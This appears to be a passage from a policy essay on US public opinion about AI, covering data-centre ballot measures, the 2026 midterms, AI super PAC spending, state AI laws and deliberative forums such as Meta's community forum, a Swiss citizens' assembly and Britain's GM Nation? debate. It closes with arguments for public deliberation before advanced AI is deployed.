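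Opposition was strongest when the question was directly about data centres. The restrictive side averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centres and 79% in votes on particular projects. It averaged only 51% on five procedural rules that never mentioned data centres, such as requiring a public vote on any large development. Restrictions lost only once, also on a procedural rule, in Harwood, North Dakota, where 430 people voted.

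These towns were not a random sample, because a measure usually gets onto the ballot where people already object to something. But opposition was about as high nationally. The CBS News exit poll found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their own community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans.

The results are weaker evidence of concern about AI itself. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. Opposition also depends on how close the data centre would be, which a fear of losing control of AI would not explain. A Stockton University poll in New Jersey found that 65% opposed a data centre in their own town and 52% opposed them in the state, but respondents were split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole.

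### The races for Congress and governor

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026).

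Ohio's Senate race is the best case for the claim that concern about AI changes votes. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who lost his seat in 2024, beat the Republican Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In August, a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had reportedly called data centres an anchor around Husted's neck.

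But Democrats had many other advantages. President Trump's approval rating had fallen to 32% in one September poll, and in Pew's July survey 42% of registered voters described their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump and 22% as a vote for him. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which leaves at most about three in ten for all other issues combined.

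The exit polls can't separate these causes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but that could be because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres. Most Republicans also opposed them, but still mainly voted Republican. A better test would compare vote shifts in counties with a proposed data centre to those in similar counties without one.

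Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of the problem that people could see and vote against. This fits both the landslides on local ballots and the low ranking of AI in polls. It also suggests that the issue could matter much less to voters if electricity prices fell.

### What the super PACs bought

The two largest AI super PAC networks wanted different things. Leading the Future, which got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, opposes strict rules, particularly at state level. Public First, which Anthropic has helped to fund, supports more regulation. (It is not the London polling firm of the same name.)

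Together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) summarises. They spent $21.3 million (42%) of that for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety law as a member of New York's state assembly. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan and lost to Micah Lasher in June. He said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", but other legislators could have taken it as a warning.

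Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election, spending $7.4 million by 26 October with $34 million still in hand. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* in The Intercept, attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

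The AI super PACs' biggest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, though as a rival it had an incentive to say so.

A more widely quoted result combines AI and cryptocurrency spending. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the losing money was probably crypto's. White's later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), puts crypto's losses in just three races, including the Ohio Senate race, at $58.6 million.

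Win rates are an even worse guide to influence. Fairshake, the main crypto network, boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. An AI super PAC could get a similar record by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. Many of the AI networks' advertisements weren't about AI, so a win or loss is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI rules.

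### How partisan AI has become

Americans disagree by party about AI, but less than about most issues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. More people also answered "about the same" on AI (24%) than on any other issue.

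Much of the 65 points must come from naming the two politicians. The parties are far closer when a question leaves them out:

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, February–March) | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |
| Oppose a data centre in their community (CBS News, November) | 87% | 62% | 25 points |

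The gap between the parties is almost the same on each question, but the questions differ, so comparing them can't show whether the parties are moving apart. About half or more of Republicans took the more cautious side on each one.

Fortune reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, most Americans saw neither party as better at handling AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's record on it. So Democrats had not yet gained an advantage from Trump's unpopularity on AI.

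That may be changing, at least on data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. The advocacy group Climate Power publicised the poll, and Democrats had just spent months advertising about data centres to those voters, so the national advantage could be much smaller. But politicians tend to repeat messages that seem to have won elections. If Democrats keep campaigning against data centres and Trump keeps resisting a slowdown, voters may start to take their views on AI from their party, as they have on climate change.

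### Three attempts to make or block AI laws

The AI industry's clearest legislative defeat came on 1 July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The version passed by the House of Representatives would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

Public opinion alone can't explain such a lopsided vote. When YouGov asked about blocking state AI laws the following spring, opponents outnumbered supporters by only 9 points. Organised opposition from people with influence over senators is a better explanation. Republican governors, who objected to losing their powers, opposed the moratorium alongside attorneys general from both parties and child-safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican, had negotiated a weaker version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, but withdrew her support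 the night before the vote. After the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, so the 99 included people who still wanted one. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The changes brought it closer to a law California had already passed and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

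Public support for AI rules may help explain why Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026, signed the bill at all. Industry lobbying and California's example better explain what the final version contained. Unlike the companies subject to the law, very few voters would have noticed the difference between a $1 million fine and a $10 million one.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI development had the most public attention but made the least progress. A poll taken around the time of the September thread found majority support for it. Congress had not passed a pause by 30 October, when Mousicos reported that it had passed no federal laws on AI. That report is slightly too strong, because the Take It Down Act of 2025 covers AI-made sexual images.

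Events explain the attention to the bill better than its contents do, since Sanders was already working on it before the thread. The bill stalled partly because most people who want AI to slow down don't want it to stop. Even sympathetic Democrats asked for less. Common Dreams reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" only until rules were in place, including mandatory safeguards and testing. The president also opposes a slowdown, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

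### Why large majorities often don't get their way

Politicians worry mainly about how many people will change their vote over an issue, which can be very different from how many people agree. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, and 80% support an AI safety rule while 20% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the rule, a representative who backs it gains 1,600 votes and loses 2,000.

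In general, if a share *s* of voters supports a rule, and it would decide the votes of a fraction *a* of supporters and *b* of opponents, backing it wins votes only when

*s* × *a* > (1 − *s*) × *b*.

When 80% of people support a policy, they prevail only if they care more than a quarter as much as opponents do. At 60% support, they must care more than two-thirds as much.

Another problem for AI rules is that their opponents include companies with a lot of money at stake. The benefits of a safety rule are spread thinly over the whole population, so few people have a reason to lobby for it in their free time. A company that the rule would delay by six months can afford full-time lobbyists. It can also pay for advertisements that attack a legislator on an unrelated issue, and even a super PAC's unspent money may make legislators careful.

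Congressional staff didn't expect voters to punish inaction on AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior staffers, only 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. The survey came before the summer's hacking incidents and the September thread, but legislators are unlikely to spend much time on a bill that their staff think voters don't care about.

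In the United States, it is also easier to block a bill than to pass one. A bill usually has to get through committees in both chambers, win 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and avoid a veto. This hurts both sides, since it helped defeat the moratorium on state laws and also makes a federal pause unlikely.

The Take It Down Act passed almost unanimously despite these obstacles. The harm was easy to picture, identifiable victims campaigned for the bill, and several large technology companies supported it. A rule on loss of control has none of these advantages yet, and any version strict enough to slow the leading companies would probably lose the support of at least some of them.

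The local votes on data centres avoided the problem in a different way. In a ballot measure, a person who cares slightly counts as much as one who cares intensely, provided both vote, and nobody has to weigh data centres against inflation or abortion. A majority that would barely influence a Senate race can therefore win easily. Local voters can keep a data centre out of their town, which may raise costs and slow the industry down, but they have no say over what a company trains in the data centres it already has.

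## What organised public deliberation has produced

Organised public discussions of AI have mostly covered chatbots, data protection or automated decisions, and hardly ever how powerful AI should become. Participants have often changed their minds, more often in AI's favour than against it. There is much less evidence that governments or companies changed their plans because of these discussions.

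### Stanford's poll on American AI law

In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, held a Deliberative Poll on how to regulate AI. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberation whose agenda came from a Colorado consumer law passed in 2024. The law covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people, but not generative AI such as chatbots. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use such software. The before-and-after figures are in a separate final report, not in the lab's summary.

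The size of the groups limits what any such figures can show. If about half of the national control group supported a proposal at the end, support among the participants would have to differ by about 9 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. In Colorado, the difference would have to be about 18 points. Tracking how each person's answers changed makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but the Colorado groups were still too small to detect a modest shift.

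It is hard to argue that the poll changed the law. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the main duties from February to June 2026 before the participants met. By March 2026, a working group that included the head of the state's chamber of commerce had unanimously backed changes to the law, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The Trump administration had criticised the law, and others blamed it for driving AI business away. That opposition is enough to explain the rewrite.

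The lab did have access to national politicians. In December 2025 it helped host a symposium in Washington on public attitudes to AI, and two members of Congress were among the 50 attendees. The Hoover Institution, another host, published an account that covers hiring software, schools and public trust but doesn't mention the October poll.

### What a control group can show

Answers can change between two surveys for reasons other than the forum, so researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

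effect of the forum = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

Meta and a Stanford lab held a forum on chatbots on 28 and 29 October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, a third of whom were interested in taking part. YouGov invited 3,974 of these people and kept 1,502 as controls. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a later study of opinion change at the forum, confirms that the assignment was random. Of those invited, 1,545 took part, and 1,108 of the controls answered both surveys.

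The participants spent the weekend discussing 38 proposals in small video groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was rude. Each proposal came with arguments for and against, and the groups agreed on questions to put to panels of experts.

One proposal would have let chatbots use someone's past conversations to improve the service without telling that person. In the United States, opposition rose from 36% to 52% over the weekend. The table shows the change in average support on a 10-point scale. The control group's change is the difference between the two published columns, and an asterisk marks an effect unlikely to be due to chance.

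| Country | Change among participants | Change among controls | Effect of the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15* |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60* |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49* |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |

The German control group held no discussions, but its opinions shifted about half as far as the participants' did, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Without a control group, the organisers would have attributed twice as large a change in Germany to the weekend.

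The forum had no clear effect on opinions about most proposals. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty differences were statistically significant, including only four of the 36 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven out of 144, so the forum did change some opinions, but its effect is unclear in about four-fifths of cases. They argue that an unchanged opinion is also informative, since people kept it after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable, though someone who paid no attention would also keep the same opinion.

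Discussion did not always make people want stricter rules. Before the event, 34% of Americans wanted a chatbot to announce that it was a machine every time it answered a question, and afterwards 19% did. More of them came to prefer a periodic reminder or a notice when the user signs up, presumably because they had considered how annoying constant announcements would be.

Participants in all four countries also became more positive about AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, for example from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. These are before-and-after changes that don't subtract the change in the control group. The share who had ever used a chatbot like ChatGPT also rose, by 7 to 12 points, so some people may have become more positive about AI because they had tried it, rather than because of what they heard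 in the discussions.

Random assignment does less to make groups comparable when many people drop out. Only 39% of those invited to Meta's forum took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually open to persuasion. Before the event, participants in Germany differed significantly from controls on 13 of the 36 proposals, while those in the United States differed on only one, so the American comparison is more trustworthy. Recruitment also casts doubt on the report's claim that its results apply to each country's whole population. Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov first interviewed took part, and weighting can't correct for participants' curiosity about AI.

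An ordinary control group also can't show which part of a forum changed people's minds. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* reports two control groups for a Deliberative Poll on the future of California, one of which received the video briefing. Any difference between the two control groups comes from the video, and any difference between the video group and the participants comes from the rest of the event. If the video accounted for most of the change, organisers could save a lot of money by sending everyone the video instead of holding the event.

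### Does learning about AI make people like it?

The Meta result fits an earlier Deliberative Poll on the use of AI in public services. Participants considered using AI to decide where to settle refugees, help people on welfare into work, and decide on parole. Arnesen and colleagues report, in an abstract published by Stanford's centre for research on democracy (CDDRL), that participants became more supportive of these uses once they knew more about them. This study also had a control group.

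Broader research on Deliberative Polls has found large changes in average opinion and gains in knowledge. Opposing sides also move closer together on some divisive subjects, but *DeliberationBench* (2026) limits this finding to complicated policy questions, not symbolic ones tied to people's identity. AI regulation seems to be a policy question for most Americans, though it could become a matter of identity if the parties treat positions on it as a sign of loyalty. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* adds that the evidence of opponents moving closer comes from in-person meetings, so it may not apply to video calls.

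These results don't establish that informed people will always favour AI. The Arnesen study and Meta's forum covered particular uses of AI that most people can picture. People may well find a welfare office's program less alarming than expected once they learn how it would be used, but learning how the leading companies test their most powerful models may not reassure them. The audience at Soares's Harvard talk became more worried about extinction, although its members had chosen to attend and there was no control group.

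### Other forums with AI companies

Meta's forum was the second in a series. In November 2025 the Stanford lab organised a forum on AI agents with six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) and 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing an action. The lab's announcement gives no percentages for these findings. A Meta forum on AI-powered wearable devices followed, with 300 Americans and 250 Indians (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*).

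The companies have promised little in return. Cohere's chief AI officer said the forum on agents showed the importance of the company's "key focus areas", which suggests Cohere heard support for what it was already doing. The report on the 2023 forum ends with general hopes that it will help people identify the risks of chatbots, but does not name anything Meta would change.

One episode casts doubt on whether these events guide company policy. In 2023 Meta's forum asked whether chatbots should keep to friendly companionship and avoid romance. Participants in all four countries supported that limit before the discussions started, with averages between 7.4 and 8.2 out of 10. Two years later Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had permitted its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, a passage that Meta then removed. Alice Siu, who helps to run the Stanford lab and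 has worked closely with Meta, responded to the reports by writing that a small group of people often sets the rules for AI "behind closed doors" (Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*).

### The citizens' assembly of French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends writing proposals on AI. The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the residents were selected.

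Letters to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office produced 734 completed questionnaires, and 177 respondents were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 names from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

| | Answered the survey | Volunteered | Took part |
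|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Right-leaning (8 to 10 on a 10-point scale) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Volunteers were more educated and less right-leaning than people who only answered the survey. The adjustment in the final draw worked as intended, narrowing the political gap and reversing the education gap. But only 2.5% of the people who got a letter volunteered, and the draw could not include the rest. The organisers think the technical subject put off some people who felt they knew too little about AI.

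The participants spent most of the first weekend learning. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL centre explained how AI works and what data and energy it needs, and two members of the Swiss parliament discussed regulation and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. After more talks and questions on the second day, the participants had identified eight groups of issues. On the second weekend they cut these to five and divided into working groups to draft proposals. The full assembly then debated and voted on the proposals, editing the wording together on a large screen.

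The report counts 20 proposals, although its English translation lists 19. Half were for society at large and half for politicians. The assembly asked for:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies, and lasting public funding for AI research
- a tax or levy on AI providers whose products cause permanent job losses
- an official label for work made by humans, and stronger copyright
- an independent body to check whether AI users and providers follow ethical rules
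- more money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and other activities that bring people together in person.

An AI expert would be unlikely to suggest the last of these. The participants worried about an "all-AI" world and urged everyone to keep human friends. They summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master". Even so, the 39 who answered an exit survey reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The assembly had no control group, but it's hard to see what else would have changed their views in two weeks.

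The proposals have no official standing, and no public authority had promised to act on them or reply. The organisers planned to publicise them and explore how they might inform later debates. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* calls the report "a compass for policymakers".

### Who controls the agenda and the briefing

An organiser can influence a forum by choosing its speakers and documents. In Switzerland, the EPFL centre arranged the event, shared the cost with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, and supplied a speaker for each of the first two days. The assembly then proposed lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. The participants may have thought of this on their own. In the survey beforehand, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Still, EPFL's role in the event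 would give a sceptical politician an easy reason to dismiss the proposal.

Participants rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, which is good evidence that nobody pushed a view on them. It is weaker evidence that the briefing was balanced, because people new to a subject can't easily notice what the speakers left out.

Stanford's usual safeguard is an outside committee that checks the briefing materials. In Meta's 2023 forum, the committee also supplied many of the experts who answered questions. For the forum on AI agents, the reviewers came from universities and from non-profits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. This safeguard protects participants from a one-sided account of the questions on the agenda, but it doesn't determine which questions are asked. The 2023 questions included whether chatbots should tell offensive jokes or remember past conversations, but not whether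 Meta should build more capable models.

Letting participants choose the issues, as the Swiss assembly did, reduces the organiser's control but doesn't remove it, because people tend to choose from what they have just heard about.

### Forums on superintelligence, and the Pro-Human Assembly

No mini-public seems to have made superintelligence or human extinction its main subject. Judging by its name, the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence sounds the closest. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) calls it the first national public assembly on AI governance. But much AI policy uses "high risk" more narrowly. In Colorado's law, for instance, the term covers systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a home, so the assembly's name alone doesn't show that anyone there discussed extinction.

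The Swiss assembly could have taken up loss of control, which many people in the region cared about. In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. When respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, judging from the shares in the report, and about 17% chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers. Yet the assembly made jobs one of its five issues and wrote no proposal on loss of control. The closest it came was a line in the preamble calling for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

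This may be because the main topics of the talks did not include superintelligence, or because 40 people in Lausanne felt that Switzerland could do little about companies in California. Or the participants may have considered it and decided that other problems were more pressing. The report doesn't explain how the eight groups of issues became five in enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

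Nobody knows how opinion on a pause would change after people spent a weekend hearing balanced arguments. Polls have recorded only first reactions, in which large majorities worry about AI's threat to human survival and smaller majorities would halt its development.

The Pro-Human Assembly of 15 September 2026 addressed control over advanced AI, but it was a political conference. The Future of Life Institute organised the all-day event in Washington to persuade Congress to move faster on AI. The speakers included Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). In March the institute had published the 33 principles behind its "pro-human" movement, including one that humans must remain in charge of AI. The institute had therefore settled its main conclusions six months before the assembly met,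 and none of the reports mentions members chosen by lot.

It may well have been useful as a conference, because it showed that people who agree on almost nothing else wanted curbs on AI. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes it as part of new pressure on Washington to act. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Her support came a week after Coxon's resignation thread, though, so she had other reasons to speak up then.

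Other organisers also use the word "assembly" for meetings of invited people. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. One of its main recommendations was that Britain set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

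### "GM Nation?"

In 2003 Britain held a national debate about genetically modified (GM) crops, when none were being grown there commercially and the government had to decide whether to allow it. An official advisory commission had recommended the debate. The government paid for it, and an independent board ran it under the title "GM Nation?"

The board began by asking small groups of ordinary people what the debate should be about. Then, over six weeks in June and July, anyone could attend one of several hundred local meetings, read the materials or fill in a questionnaire. The organisers received about 37,000 questionnaires, and more than half of the respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

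The board knew that an open debate would attract people with strong views, so it also recruited 77 people who resembled the wider public and had not been active on the issue. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks learning more about GM crops, and met again. They began with much less definite opinions than the people at the open meetings. By the end they saw more possible benefits, especially for medicine and poorer countries, but were also more worried about the risks. The board concluded that the more people engage with GM, the more their attitudes harden.

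Independent evaluators led by Tom Horlick-Jones doubted that conclusion. They commissioned a survey of about 1,400 people that summer, in which roughly 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and most of the others had no firm view. The open meetings had correctly indicated that more people opposed GM food than supported it, but greatly overstated how many had made up their minds. The questionnaire and the survey asked different questions, which explains part of the gap but probably not most of it.

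The 77 people provide better, though not strong, evidence of how learning affects opinion, because there was no control group and they were too few to say much about the country. They do show that people can become more cautious about a technology as they learn about it, unlike the participants in Meta's forum. British people in 2003 had also lived through the scandal over "mad cow disease", when ministers wrongly insisted that beef was safe. The more they looked into GM crops, the more often they would have come across the government and large companies, neither of which they trusted.

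Participants had to debate the technology without some of the best evidence about it, because the government's scientific review came out a few days after the meetings ended and the results of large field trials followed in October.

In March 2004 the government rejected a blanket ban. It approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape because the field trials had found that the way farmers managed these crops harmed wildlife. A few weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on growing it in Britain, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic.

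Opponents of GM crops got much of what they wanted, but it's hard to attribute that to the debate. The decisions on beet and rape followed the field trials, and supermarkets had been removing GM ingredients from their own products since 1999, so farmers would have struggled to sell the maize anyway. The debate may have made the approval harder to use by leading ministers to set stricter conditions, but that is different from the government accepting the public's answer.

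### How often governments adopt recommendations

The most encouraging figures come from a 2020 review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Public authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations from about three-quarters of the forums for which the OECD had information, though they carried out none from about one in ten.

That information covered only 55 of the nearly 300 forums in the review. Authorities have more reason to publicise that they acted on a forum's advice than that they ignored it, so the true rate is probably lower. Many of the forums also dealt with local planning or services, where the authority that sought the advice could carry it out alone, whereas a national rule on AI would have to get through parliament despite industry lobbying.

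France's citizens' convention on climate shows how much the rate also depends on who is counting. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot met over seven weekends to work out how to cut French greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. Of the 149 proposals they produced, Macron rejected three and said he accepted the other 146, which would be 98%.

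By the spring of 2021, when France's main climate bill was before parliament, the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had taken up only about 10% of the proposals from the Citizens' Convention on Climate unchanged. Including proposals that were adopted in a weaker form would give a higher figure, and either way of counting can be defended. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half, which left many of the flights in place. When the members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

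Macron's promise probably made the disappointment worse, but it also gave the members and the press something to hold him to. The AI forums had no such promise, so a government that ignores the Swiss proposals will not have broken its word. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a recurrent criticism of public participation, that people deliberate and issue recommendations but the institution's response is opaque or never comes. Weinberg suggests that independent auditors could trace each recommendation to the decision that accepted or rejected it and publish the result. That would be cheap compared with the forum, and it would make the next count of adopted recommendations more reliable.

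Ireland has put some citizens' assembly proposals to a binding national vote. One assembly recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed. But in 2024 voters rejected two amendments on family and care by wide margins. These also began with a citizens' assembly, although the government rewrote its proposals before the vote.

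## Arguments for and against public deliberation before advanced AI is deployed

Past forums have rarely determined what a government did, so the case for holding one about advanced AI rests mainly on argument. Most people who make these arguments have a mini-public in mind, such as a citizens' assembly that reports to lawmakers before companies deploy a new generation of AI. But some of the arguments also apply to open debate, which nobody organises or controls.

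### Consent, irreversible steps and values

The simplest argument for public deliberation is that it is wrong to expose people to a grave danger without giving them a say, even if no harm follows. Advanced AI may expose everyone to such a danger, and nobody has asked for their consent. On this view, companies should not deploy it until the public has had a say.

Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of claiming to respect democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, argues more mildly that people who depend on schools, employers and public agencies deserve a voice in how those institutions use AI. The companies accept the principle, at least in public. Daly notes that OpenAI has called for key decisions about AI to go through democratic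 processes, and Amodei made a similar point in his September essay.

The best reply to the argument from individual consent is that societies impose risks all the time without asking each person. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and people who live under a flight path never agreed to the small chance of a crash. If everyone had a veto, nobody could drive or fly. An assembly wouldn't provide individual consent either. If 100 Americans chosen by lot approved a new AI system, nearly 270 million other adults would not have agreed to it. The argument therefore supports only the claim that a risk this large needs approval through some fair public procedure, and an ordinary vote in a legislature might be enough.

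Another argument for deliberating before deployment is that some steps cannot be undone, so the public can only influence them beforehand. Voters can correct most bad laws at the next election, but they can't reverse human extinction or recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded copies. Technologies are also easiest to steer before they spread.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about steering technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the motor car, whose worst problem, according to a British royal commission in the 1900s, was the dust it threw up from unsurfaced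 roads. Nobody could have known then how many people cars would kill, or that cities would grow up around them.

Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change early, when its effects are hardest to predict. This supports early deliberation but also exposes its main weakness. A citizens' assembly on cars in 1906 would probably have focused on the dust they raised rather than their long-term effects. Amodei similarly argues that 2023 was too early for a useful pause. Collingridge preferred choices that are easy to correct later. An assembly on AI might do better to ask which steps would be hardest to reverse, and what evidence a company should need before taking them, than to try to predict what AI will do.

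Irreversibility is an argument for public deliberation only before AI deployments that can't be undone. A company can withdraw most AI products if they turn out badly, so the argument doesn't justify holding a public assembly before each new chatbot. A decision to wait can also be irreversible, as it is for a patient who dies before a treatment arrives.

A third argument is that the public should decide how much risk to accept, because that is a question of values rather than fact. Experts can estimate how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster and how much good it might do. But those estimates can't settle whether the good is worth the danger, and experts have no more authority on that question than anyone else. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that technology companies, experts or politicians cannot answer dilemmas that are political by nature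 on their own.

Other industries already work with limits of this kind. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the highest risk that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, or 100 times that limit. His figure is only a personal judgement. An assembly could still choose a limit for AI without knowing how to train a model, and experts could then argue about whether a company was within it.

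In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but that the companies themselves define the risk thresholds these evaluators would use.

Facts and values are hard to separate when the facts are so uncertain. Engineers can estimate how often a pressure vessel fails because thousands have been in use for decades. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, and serious researchers' estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to well over 10%. If an assembly set a numerical limit on that risk, the whole dispute would shift to the estimate, and a company could meet the limit by choosing optimistic assessors. The assembly would therefore also have to say who makes the estimate and what should happen when experts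 disagree.

### Does leaving people out cause a backlash?

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) that an industry needs a "social license", meaning informal public acceptance of what it does. If a few unpopular people make all the important decisions, he argues, the industry loses that acceptance and people turn against the technology as a whole. He says companies and governments that want to avoid this should involve the public early. He warned in June that mass opposition would grow, and the local votes against data centres in November fit that warning.

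But those votes don't show that exclusion caused the opposition. Voters were more worried about electricity bills than about AI itself, and a say in how chatbots behave wouldn't lower those bills. Most people also never hear about a mini-public, so taking part in one could probably reconcile only the participants. Britain's debate on GM crops gives little reason to expect even that, since people became more worried about the risks as they learned more.

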